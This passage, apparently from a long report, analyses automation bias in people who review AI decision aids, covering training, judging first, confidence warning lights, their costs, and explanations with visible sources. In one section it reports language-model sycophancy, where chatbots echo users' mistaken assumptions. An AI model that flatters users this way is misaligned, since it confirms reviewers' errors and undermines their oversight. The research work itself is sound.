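| Overrides selectively and well | 25 of 50 | 10 of 950 | 2.31 | 1.15 |
| Overrides selectively and badly | 10 of 50 | 25 of 950 | 1.10 | 1.39 |
| Always follows their own view | 40 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 1.68 | 0 |

The first two reviewers both agree with the machine 96.5% of the time, but the first is twice as sensitive as the second. The third is more sensitive than the second but leaves three times as many errors as the second does, because a reviewer with a criterion of zero rejects far too many outputs from a machine that is usually right. In the standard version of the theory, if the third reviewer kept the same sensitivity but raised their criterion to about 1.75, they would override only about 14 outputs. They would catch about nine errors and spoil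 four or five correct outputs, leaving around 45 errors instead of 200. The criterion that leaves the fewest errors rises as the machine becomes more accurate, so a good reviewer will rarely override a very accurate machine.

Measuring sensitivity and criterion separately also shows which of them an intervention has changed. For example, the false feedback that led volunteers to miss fewer cancers moved their criterion but not their sensitivity. Similarly, if an office warns its reviewers about the machine's mistakes and then sees more overrides, the reviewers might only have become more willing to override, without getting better at telling when the machine is wrong.

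Overall accuracy can hide such a shift. In the word-puzzle experiment, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who saw its recommendations needed less evidence to accept that a theme was present than those without AI, but were about as accurate overall, because they missed fewer themes and wrongly reported more. If they were judging whether a suspect matched the evidence, the same shift would mean more false accusations. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling whether a theme was present, but their knowledge did not affect how much evidence they required. Each person judged only 20 puzzles, half of them for practice, so the experiment needs repeating with professionals and longer tasks.

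A reviewer with a sensitivity near zero has made the decisions almost no more accurate, but the sensitivity alone does not show why. The reviewer may have approved the outputs unread, or read every file without understanding it, as many of the workers checking greenhouse gas figures apparently did. To tell these apart, the institution also needs a record of which documents the reviewer opened. A reviewer who never opened the file was rubber-stamping, while one who opened it and still missed an error that it plainly showed may need to learn more about the subject.

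## What training changes and what it leaves unchanged

An institution whose reviewers miss errors can train them without changing any software, and the reviewers can apply what they learn to later systems. Supporters argue that training is essential because people rarely catch mistakes they don't expect. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial among doctors in Pakistan, starts from the premise that language models produce inaccurate information, so doctors need to learn what the models can do, where they fail and how to use them before hospitals adopt them. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, an article on treating severe infections, proposes more demanding training. Clinicians would learn to assess the patient before seeing the AI's answer and to treat that answer as a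 hypothesis, and they would practise in simulations where the AI's advice is deliberately wrong.

Some evidence suggests that knowledge of AI helps. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, cite a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues of clinicians choosing antidepressants. Clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those who were "extremely familiar" with it. They also cite Horowitz and Kahn (2023), who found that people who knew more about AI tended to show less over-reliance and under-reliance. But people who already know about AI may differ from others in other ways, so teaching others the same facts might not have the same effect.

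People who think training is not enough can accept all of this, because they claim only that ignorance is not the main reason reviewers skip the check. Their case depends on whether training changes how reviewers behave or only what they know, which may vary with the kind of training.

### Four kinds of training

A hospital pharmacist who approves doses proposed by software might receive any of these:

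- General AI literacy: a course on AI systems in general, not on this software.
- A warning about automation bias: a briefing on the habit and the errors it causes.
- Practice with an aid that fails: simulated orders in which some of the proposed doses are wrong, so that the pharmacist experiences the failures directly.
- Instruction on one system's known weak spots: for example, this software often gets doses wrong for patients on dialysis.

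Instruction on the software's weak spots shows the pharmacist which doses to check, whereas general literacy only gives a reason to be careful. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 doses, of which 20 are wrong, and 12 of the wrong ones are among the 30 doses for dialysis patients. At six minutes per check, checking all 1,000 doses would take 100 hours, while checking only the dialysis patients' doses would take three hours and cover 60% of the errors. Two in five of those doses are wrong, which makes each check worth the pharmacist's own time under the assumptions used earlier for the checking formula. The other eight errors would be spread over 970 doses that the pharmacist now has even less reason to examine.

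A 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin, which Puppart and Aru also cite, supports this kind of instruction. Participants read a short warning that the AI performed worse on data unlike what it had seen before, and this significantly reduced their over-reliance. Somebody must find the system's weak spots before writing such a warning, and the warning goes out of date when the vendor changes the system.

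### Early experiments with warnings and practice

In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) followed up the 1999 flight-simulator experiment by testing a warning about automation bias. They compared people working alone with two-person crews and also varied the briefing, as detailed in Skitka's report to NASA. As in the earlier experiment, all 144 students were told that the aid was fallible and their instruments were not. Some were told that they could check the aid's directives, and others that they must. A final group was told that they must check, and also that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what two kinds of error this causes and how to avoid them.

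| Briefing | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 |
| You must check the aid, plus an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 |

The explanation reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the "can check" briefing, but students who heard it still followed 43% of the wrong directives. Neither simply ordering students to check nor adding the word "Verify" to every directive on the screen made a significant difference.

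None of the briefings significantly affected omission errors. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. This is probably because a directive gives people an occasion to remember the warning, and they have no such occasion when the aid stays silent. The students flew straight after the briefing, so the experiment did not test whether the briefing's benefit would last through months of routine work.

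In a 2008 study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 participants supervised a simulated technical system with an aid that diagnosed the system's faults. During training, some participants saw the aid make wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had seen the errors later checked more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis, but still not all of it.

Both groups knew that the aid could fail, so the difference between them came from experience. This is evidence that training of this kind does not work mainly by correcting ignorance. But the experiment was small, and the effect might fade in practice. If the attentional model is right, months of correct outputs after the course could gradually undo the effect of seeing a few failures.

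### Why two reviews reached different verdicts

The two main reviews of this research appear to contradict each other. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". In 2012, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt listed training among the factors that can reduce the bias, along with emphasising users' accountability and changing how a system presents its advice.

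Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between preventing a bias and reducing it. The explanation that Skitka's students heard reduced the bias but did not prevent it. The 2010 verdict is correct if it means that training does not eliminate automation bias, but wrong if it means that training has no effect.

The 2010 review found "simple practice" ineffective against complacency. Such practice consists mostly of seeing a reliable aid succeed, which may even encourage people to check it less. Bahner and colleagues found, however, that practice helped when it deliberately included failures. Giving new staff a week to get used to a system is therefore not the kind of practice that evidence supports.

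### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

Skitka's students received only a briefing, so a longer course might protect people better. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (preprint 2025, *NEJM AI* 2026), a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, tested physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

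Forty-four physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could use conventional diagnostic resources and, if they wished, read recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive error-free recommendations for all six cases and the other half to receive recommendations with clinically significant errors planted in three. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted the recommendations.

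Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant belonged to. They assessed the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps the participant proposed.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct diagnosis listed first | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

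The 95% confidence interval for the 14-point difference runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the physicians with flawed advice scored about 62% on the other three. They also put the correct diagnosis first in about 62% of those other cases, so they were far from accepting every planted error.

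The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable to wrong advice, but it can't show whether training made them less vulnerable, because it had no untrained group. The trained physicians scored 14 points lower with flawed advice than with good advice. Training would have halved that gap if untrained physicians would have scored 28 points lower, and would have had no effect if their gap would also have been 14 points.

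There was also no group without AI. Physicians with error-free advice had a good answer available in every case, while those who spotted a planted error still had to work out the diagnosis alone. Part of the 14-point gap may therefore reflect lost help rather than harm from believing false advice. That part could be large, since trained physicians in the first Pakistani trial scored only 42.6% without a language model. The cases may not have been equally hard, so the scores are not directly comparable, but physicians with flawed advice may have done no worse than they would have without AI.

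Zwaan and colleagues also object that wrong advice from a human colleague does similar damage. The trial did not include advice from a colleague, so it cannot show that the physicians deferred because the advice came from a machine. If the source of the advice makes little difference, courses on how language models work address only part of the problem, and practice in disagreeing with plausible recommendations from any source might help more.

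Twenty hours of training did not make doctors' diagnoses nearly as good when the AI was wrong as when it was right, so a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch an AI's mistakes still has reason to worry. A later study by Qazi's group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested whether additional warning signals help such physicians.

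### What trained physicians gained from a language model

The first Pakistani trial, by the same group, examined the benefits of access to a language model. It enrolled 60 licensed physicians trained in AI, including language models, and randomly assigned some of them to use a model alongside conventional resources. The 58 who finished worked on up to six cases in 75 minutes. Those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%, a difference of 27.5 percentage points after adjustment. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

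The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, even though they had been trained to work with it. The physicians therefore failed to use some of its good advice. They may have rejected correct suggestions, or left out details that the scoring rewarded and that a language model tends to supply.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* concludes that its result underscores a "critical need for AI education". But every participant had taken the training course, so the trial measured only the value of the model. Untrained physicians might have gained as much from the model, or much less. The later trial also gave everyone the course, so it is similarly weak evidence against training.

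### Experiments that randomise the training

Puppart and Aru tested the effect of training on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. All of them read a short introduction to ChatGPT. About half, chosen at random, also read about how it works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. The students then solved eight maths puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT. Four of the recommendations were wrong.

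| | Introduction only | With the AI literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Criterion (*c*) | 0.51 | 0.15 |

The small fall in over-reliance was not statistically significant, but the rise in under-reliance was. The last two rows are calculated from the group averages and suggest that the text made students more willing to reject any recommendation, but no better at telling which ones were wrong. With so few students, the apparent drop in sensitivity may be due to chance.

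Whether such a shift does more good than harm depends on how often the machine is right. In the experiment, ChatGPT was right half the time. If a decision aid were right 95% of the time and reviewers responded to the text at the same rates, they would catch about one more error in every 300 outputs and reject about 50 more correct ones. General warnings about a machine's mistakes could easily do more harm than good when the machine is very accurate.

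The students who read the text reported learning how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limitations, which Puppart and Aru suggest they may already have known. They also did not take longer to decide whether to accept a recommendation. Both findings fit the argument that the students lacked effort rather than knowledge. But they spent an average of only about four minutes reading the text, so this is a poor test of a proper course.

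Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 study by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. The contrast with the Estonian result may come from differences in the texts or tasks, or from the small Estonian sample. Puppart and Aru recommend that future training also describe the tasks on which language models are reliable, so that students do not learn only to be suspicious.

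Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models work and fail, and practised judging whether an answer met its goal and revising the question if it did not. Two days later, they used a chatbot to solve six science problems, each with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

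Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the inadequate prompts, compared with 66.7% for those who had not. Both groups accepted good prompts about equally often (74.4% for attendees against 79.2%, not a significant difference). After accepting an inadequate prompt, attendees asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also judged the correctness of the chatbot's answers better, and their final scores were modestly higher.

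This result is encouraging because the pupils seem to have become more discerning, whereas the Estonian students became more suspicious in general. The workshop also changed the pupils' behaviour as well as their knowledge, and the change lasted at least two days. However, the researchers assigned whole classes by timetable instead of randomising individuals, and excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. The 116 who remained may have differed in ways that favoured the workshop group. The pupils were also 13 to 15 years old and had a single session of science problems, while a claims reviewer may have hundreds of similar cases and a target to meet.

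Training can also affect what the machine produces. Language models tend to agree with their users (sycophancy), so a model may appear to confirm a reviewer's mistake when they discuss a case with it. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) reports a study of this with 60 adults with little chatbot experience. They ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations, discussed their rankings with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version.

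All participants watched a video on AI literacy that mentioned sycophancy. They then randomly received either general advice on writing prompts or advice aimed at sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence. With the targeted advice, GPT-4o became much less likely to repeat a participant's wrong item at the same position in the ranking. But it was no less likely to include the wrong item somewhere, and the final rankings were no more accurate. The experiment shows that the targeted advice added little to the outcome, but not that the video was useless, because both groups had watched it.

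Most of these experiments involved pupils or members of the public, and none followed professionals who review a machine's outputs every day. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on AI's limitations and then did an exercise with a chatbot. The paper notes that research on automation bias at this stage of training is still limited.

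### Knowing about AI and checking its outputs

Institutions often assess a course by asking participants what they learned, but the answers may be a poor guide to how well they will review machine outputs. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who learned about language models by role-playing as one scored higher than a control group on an AI literacy scale (55.2 against 51.4), but not significantly higher on recognising persuasion by AI. Clerc and colleagues likewise found that pupils' self-reported familiarity with AI did not reliably predict how they handled the chatbot.

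People with greater AI literacy may also be more overconfident when they use AI. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people using ChatGPT generally overestimated how well they had done, and those with more AI literacy overestimated by more. The study compared people who already differed in literacy, so it does not show that courses cause overconfidence. The finding is still a reason for a course to include tests that show participants which errors they missed.

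### How the argument against training fares

The first premise is that people who have a machine's answer tend to stop looking for other information. Training can change this tendency, since Bahner's participants looked at more information after experiencing failures. The next premise is that people stop mainly for reasons other than ignorance. The Estonian students support it, because telling them more about ChatGPT did not make them deliberate longer. The workers who checked greenhouse gas figures remain a counterexample, though they lacked knowledge of the reporting rules, not of AI.

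The premise that training mainly corrects ignorance holds for a text or lecture about how AI works, but not for practice with an automated aid that fails, and probably not for the French workshop, where pupils rehearsed the habit of questioning an answer. Advocates of redesign therefore weaken their case if they treat a slide presentation and a simulator session as the same remedy.

None of this establishes the final premise, that changing the decision environment works better than training, since both could be inadequate. Skitka's experiment tested both, and explaining automation bias to students reduced commission errors while changing the display did not. This shows that a redesign can fail where training partly succeeds, although this redesign was weak because the word "Verify" reminded students to check without making checking easier.

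Training may be necessary even though it is not enough alone. Reviewers who do not understand an eligibility rule will gain little from a screen that displays it, and those who have never seen the machine fail may not look at the evidence beside its answer. But the students in Skitka's study still followed 43% of the wrong directives minutes after learning why people do so. An institution that cannot accept a rate close to that must change more than what its reviewers know.

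## Judging first and being warned when to doubt

An institution can also withhold a machine's advice until a reviewer has thought about the case, or attach a warning to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Both measures act at the moment of decision, so they don't depend on reviewers remembering a course. This timing does not guarantee success, since Skitka's on-screen reminder to verify made no significant difference.

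### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing is any design that makes people think before they can accept advice. The method comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt hasty judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought it into research on AI advice with an experiment on 199 online workers. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but on a quarter of the questions it overlooked the ingredient that needed replacing.

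The experiment tested three forcing designs:

- **Answer first:** participants chose without help, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.
- **On demand:** participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

For comparison, some participants saw the suggestion immediately with an explanation, and others had no AI.

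| Correctly identified the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, participants with a forcing design found the right ingredient more than three times as often as those who saw the suggestion immediately, but they still did much worse than people without AI. Forcing made almost no difference across all the questions, because it also made people less likely to benefit from good suggestions. Judging by the averages, success when the AI was right fell from roughly 72% to 67%. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

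Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that forcing works by changing how much effort thinking takes. A reviewer who has had to work out an answer first has already done most of the work of a check, and comparing that answer with the machine's takes only a moment. A 30-second wait doesn't ensure that the reviewer does this work, because they can spend it thinking about something else.

Buçinca and colleagues also reported that people performed best on the AI's wrong answers when using the designs they liked and trusted least. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, although on average they did not like them significantly less. Forcing seemed to help people more if they enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised these participants' rate of fully correct answers, which included choosing the best replacement, from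 2% to 11%. The other participants' rate rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant increase.

The second side effect is less certain than it sounds. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to replace (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so any extra benefit was in choosing the replacement. The people who enjoy effortful thinking also liked the forcing designs significantly less. If an institution let its reviewers choose whether to use such a design, some of the people the design helps most might opt out.

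### Student teachers who judged first

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports a larger test of answering first, in which 240 student teachers at a Chinese university were assigned to three groups of 80. One group judged each classroom scenario before seeing a recommendation labelled as AI-generated, another saw the recommendation first, and a third had no AI. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading recommendation treated the silence as a lack of engagement and emphasised calling on pupils at random.

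Participants chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons for it. An answer counted as correct only if both matched an expert panel's choices. Half of the 12 recommendations were misleading.

| | Judged first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading plan and reason | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

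When the advice was misleading, judging first multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 1.91, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.41 to 2.59. Those who judged first did about as well as the group without AI, while those who saw the misleading advice first did worse. The group that saw the advice first spent somewhat longer on the task, so extra time does not explain the benefit of judging first.

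With good advice, the odds ratio was 0.82, with an interval from 0.60 to 1.13. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the result is not statistically significant. But it also includes a substantial drop in accuracy. If 66% of people who see good advice first answer correctly, the result is compatible with anything from about 54% to about 69% among people who judge first. As Yan points out, the experiment was not designed to show that the two orders are equally good.

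Even a small loss of accuracy when the aid is right could matter. Suppose a decision aid is right 95% of the time, and judging first adds 16 percentage points to accuracy in the 5% of cases where the aid is wrong. That gain of 0.8 correct decisions per 100 would be cancelled by a loss of 0.9 percentage points in the other cases. The student teachers who judged first scored one point lower with good advice. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to distinguish a harmless difference from one that removes the whole benefit.

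The participants who judged first sometimes changed their answers after seeing the advice. They changed a wrong answer to a correct one on 19.5% of the items with good advice, and a correct answer to a wrong one on 10.3% of the items with misleading advice. About two weeks later, all three groups received new scenarios without AI, and the results were inconclusive.

Yan did not preregister the analysis, and the 218 people in it all came from one university and answered the same 12 scenarios in the same order. The procedures also differed in more than the order of advice, because only the group that saw the advice first received a prompt to reread the scenario before giving a final answer. Extra prompting therefore can't explain the benefit for those who judged first, but the experiment does not show which part of their procedure helped.

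### Advice on request or after a disagreement

A reviewer who judges first may not need to see the machine's answer every time. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Members of the public decided whether two photographs showed the same person, as an officer does when checking a passport. The AI judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly.

In the first of three preregistered experiments, 80 participants could press a key to see the AI's answer, and they did so for 27% of the pairs. They tended to follow the advice they requested, even when it was wrong, probably because they asked when they were unsure. A reviewer who is wrong but confident won't ask for advice that could correct the mistake. Compared with showing advice every time, showing it only on request led to slightly more errors where the AI was right, but made no significant difference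 overall.

In the third experiment, 86 participants gave their own answer and saw the AI's only if it differed. The paper's figures account for all the errors:

| Share of all decisions | Advice shown every time | Advice only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the AI's mistake unprompted and saw no advice | – | 1.9% |
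| All errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |

The total difference was not statistically significant, but participants were fairly good at telling when to concede to the AI. They kept their answer 84% of the time when the AI contradicted a correct one, compared with 41% when it rightly contradicted a wrong one.

Reviewers who ended up with the AI's wrong answer had most often made the same mistake independently. The two answers then matched, so the software had no disagreement to flag and the reviewer had no reason to look again. Every design that relies on disagreement misses these shared errors, and the problem becomes more serious the more the reviewer's errors overlap with the machine's.

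Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance. That describes the first experiment better than the third, in which participants also rejected less of the good advice. It is still sensible, as they recommend, to delay advice in high-risk work such as passport control and healthcare, and to give it immediately where the stakes are low and time is short. They add that if an algorithm is far more accurate than people, rejecting its correct answers becomes the bigger problem.

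### Physicians who saw the AI's answer first

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, varied when 153 primary care physicians saw an AI's advice. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. Each physician diagnosed skin conditions from 12 photographs, and the AI was right about 79% of the time. Some physicians diagnosed each case before seeing the advice. Others saw the advice from the start, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden.

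Whether physicians saw the AI's answer before or after making their own diagnosis made no significant difference to the accuracy of their final diagnoses. The estimated difference was two percentage points, with an interval from nine points in one direction to five in the other. The study also counted "deferential" physicians, who were right only on cases the AI got right. Among physicians who received explanations from a language model, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. Xu and colleagues call their findings on order "clear evidence" for having clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu describes the physicians' deference as a form of automation bias.

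The evidence for physicians is weaker. The study divided them among eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 in each, so a difference of 19 points amounts to three or four people. The measure of deference is also doubtful because it may partly reflect difficulty with dermatology. Each physician saw only two or three cases where the AI was wrong, and unaided physicians put the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. If those cases were as hard as the rest, roughly three physicians in four would have got all of them wrong without any AI and still counted as deferential.

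Judging first could still be good practice for these physicians. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article on the study, Zewe suggests asking for the user's hypothesis first and then using the AI to point out other conditions to consider. That would keep the main benefit of the AI's advice, which raised the physicians' rate of correct first diagnoses by more than 20 points.

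### Where forcing did not help

*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which forcing also failed. In it, 373 people used AI recommendations to make decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. All three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias that the recommendations introduced, particularly among participants with a low need for cognition. One plausible reason is that people have little to check in a forecast of violence, so thinking for longer may only produce another guess, whereas it can help them find the rice in a photograph of a meal.

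*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested a different design, which showed participants only part of the explanation for a suggestion and left them to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but complete ones reduced it more. When an explanation makes an answer easy to check, withholding part of it to make people think can be counterproductive.

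*Who Does What?*, a paper on language models' roles in decisions, cites research in which cognitive forcing made automation bias worse. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can reduce performance and trust. The case for judging first is therefore strongest when a reviewer can reach a reasonable answer alone and the machine is wrong fairly often.

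### A traffic light beside the advice

A warning on individual cases requires less effort from reviewers, because they can concentrate on the outputs that seem doubtful. Qazi and colleagues tested such a warning in 2026, after their earlier trial found that flawed advice misled physicians with AI training. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

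The trial's control group saw the recommendations alone, while the other group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, meant to set realistic expectations. The second was a rating of the specific recommendation, shown as a number and a coloured light, which averaged the confidence of three language models from different families.

According to the trial's registration, red meant that the three models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was above that level but below 100%, and green that all three models' confidence was 100%. Qazi and colleagues planned to use Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 as the raters. GPT-5.1 had also supplied the recommendations.

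Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The scorers did not know which group each physician was in. If the cues made no difference on the three sound recommendations, the gain on the three flawed ones was about 15 points. That would be a substantial benefit for physicians who had already completed a course, although the confidence interval is also consistent with a small one.

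The trial tested both cues together, so their separate effects are unknown. The light probably mattered more, because ChatGPT's published accuracy alone could have encouraged too much trust. Half of the recommendations were wrong, presumably a much higher rate than that figure would suggest. In an earlier face-matching experiment that Kokje and colleagues cite, participants followed an AI more when told it was highly accurate, even though its real accuracy had not changed.

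Other confidence signals have done less well. In the meal experiment, participants who saw the AI's confidence level whenever it was unsure did not perform significantly better than those who saw only its explanation. In the second face-matching experiment, showing the software's similarity score for the two faces as a percentage did not improve participants' accuracy, whether the score appeared automatically or on request. The traffic light may have helped because it is easier to interpret than a similarity score and drew on the outputs of other models.

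### When the warning is wrong

The light probably had an easier task in the trial than it would have in a hospital. The researchers had inserted the errors, so none of the models had made the mistakes they were checking. A model has more trouble detecting its own mistakes, and models trained on similar material may make the same ones. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that many models in a radiology test gave wrong findings with full confidence. Averaging three models helps if one of them has low confidence in a wrong answer, but not if all three have high confidence in it.

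The light is then another decision aid, and reviewers can over-rely on it as they did on the first. A green light on a wrong diagnosis makes a commission error more likely, because the physician sees one machine's recommendation apparently confirmed by three others. Reviewers may also stop examining cases without a red light, as they might when an alarm fails to sound, and so overlook the errors the light missed.

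This may leave an institution worse off, depending on how carefully its reviewers worked before. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a check takes six minutes and finds 60% of the errors among the outputs checked. Either a good or a poor light turns red for 95 of the 950 correct outputs. The good light also turns red for 40 of the 50 errors, while the poor one, whose models tend to make the same mistakes as the decision aid, turns red for only 15.

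| What reviewers check | Outputs checked | Hours spent | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 100 | 30 |
| Red outputs, good light | 135 | 13.5 | 24 |
| Red outputs, poor light | 110 | 11 | 9 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even the poor light is an improvement for reviewers who had been approving everything unread. With it, reviewers who had been checking every case would save 89 hours but miss 21 more errors. With the good light, they would save 86.5 hours and miss six more errors, which many institutions would accept. These figures are invented, and they don't count the correct outputs that reviewers would wrongly overturn after a false warning.

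False warnings would also be much more common than in the trial. With half of the recommendations wrong, a red light from the good system would be right about 89% of the time. In the example, where 5% of outputs are wrong, it would be right only 30% of the time. Reviewers who find nothing wrong behind seven in ten red lights may begin to dismiss them, as physicians already do with frequent alerts. An institution could set a stricter threshold to show fewer red lights, but it would then miss more errors.

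An institution can measure most of this before it relies on a warning light. It needs to collect a sample of the decision aid's real mistakes, not planted ones, and count how many the light flags. It also has to keep checking some of the outputs the light marks green, or it won't learn how many errors they contain.

### What the remedies cost

Delay is the easiest drawback to calculate. Waiting 30 seconds per case adds 50 minutes to a day of 100 cases. For the 300,000 payment requests that Cigna's doctors denied over two months, the delays would have totaled 2,500 hours, compared with the roughly 100 hours the doctors spent. An institution that bought a system to avoid that work is unlikely to accept the delay.

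How much work judging first adds depends on how much the reviewer would do anyway. Radiologists have to look at the scan, so recording a finding before the AI's marks appear takes little extra time. Caseworkers can note whether they would grant a benefit and why. But a lawyer who wrote a contract before reading the AI's draft would gain nothing from the draft, so the most a lawyer can usefully do first is list the clauses it should contain. Judging first is also unsuitable when the machine is useful because it is fast, as with an alert that a patient may be having a stroke.

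Users also have to tolerate the design. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects professionals in medicine and law to accept more friction, but says users of consumer tools and routine systems usually abandon anything that demands mental effort. Employees often can't abandon a system, but they can skip the thinking it is meant to require. A claims reviewer with a quota can enter "deny" as a first answer without opening the file, and the record will wrongly show that the reviewer made an independent judgement.

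The traffic light takes almost none of the reviewer's time until it turns red. The institution has to pay for three more models to assess each output, and for the checks that follow a red light. In the example with the good light, reviewers would spend 13.5 hours on every 1,000 outputs, so the traffic light suits high volumes better than judging first does. It would achieve little if managers left no time for the checks.

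Buçinca and colleagues propose using the most effective forcing designs only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. A decision aid could withhold its answer when the rating models flag it as doubtful, and show it immediately otherwise. Errors that the models don't flag would still get through, so an institution should also withhold the answer in some cases chosen at random. A reviewer with 100 cases a day who had to judge five random ones first, at six minutes each, would spend half an hour on them. If someone later established the correct answers, the recorded answers would also show how often the reviewer and the machine were each right on the same cases.

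## Explanations and evidence with a visible source

Unlike making reviewers judge first or warning them about doubtful outputs, explanations and provenance can make an output easier to check. An explanation is text or an image that the machine produces about its own answer. Provenance is a record of where a claim comes from, such as a document, passage, measurement or image. This source exists independently of the machine, so even if the system misreads a document and gives a plausible explanation for its answer, a reviewer can still check the answer against the document.

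### A misread payslip

Suppose a welfare office pays a benefit to people who earn less than $1,600 a month before tax. An applicant sends in her March payslip, which shows gross pay of $1,450 for the month and, one line below, $4,350 for the year to date. The decision aid mistakes the larger figure for her monthly pay and recommends a refusal. The caseworker who has to approve the refusal might see any of these displays:

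- **A bare score:** "Refuse, 97% confidence."
- **A fluent reason:** "The applicant earns $4,350 a month, well above the limit of $1,600. Her hours appear stable, so her income is unlikely to fall below the limit soon."
- **A citation:** the same reason, with a link to the payslip.
- **The highlighted line:** an image of the payslip beside the words "earns $4,350 a month", with the relevant line marked and the lines around it visible.

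The score gives the caseworker nothing to check, so they would have to assess the application from the beginning. The fluent reason contains the error, but it would read the same if the applicant did earn $4,350 a month. The citation shows where to look, but the caseworker still has to open the payslip and find the figure. With the highlighted line, "year to date" appears beside "a month", so the caseworker can see the mistake without opening anything.

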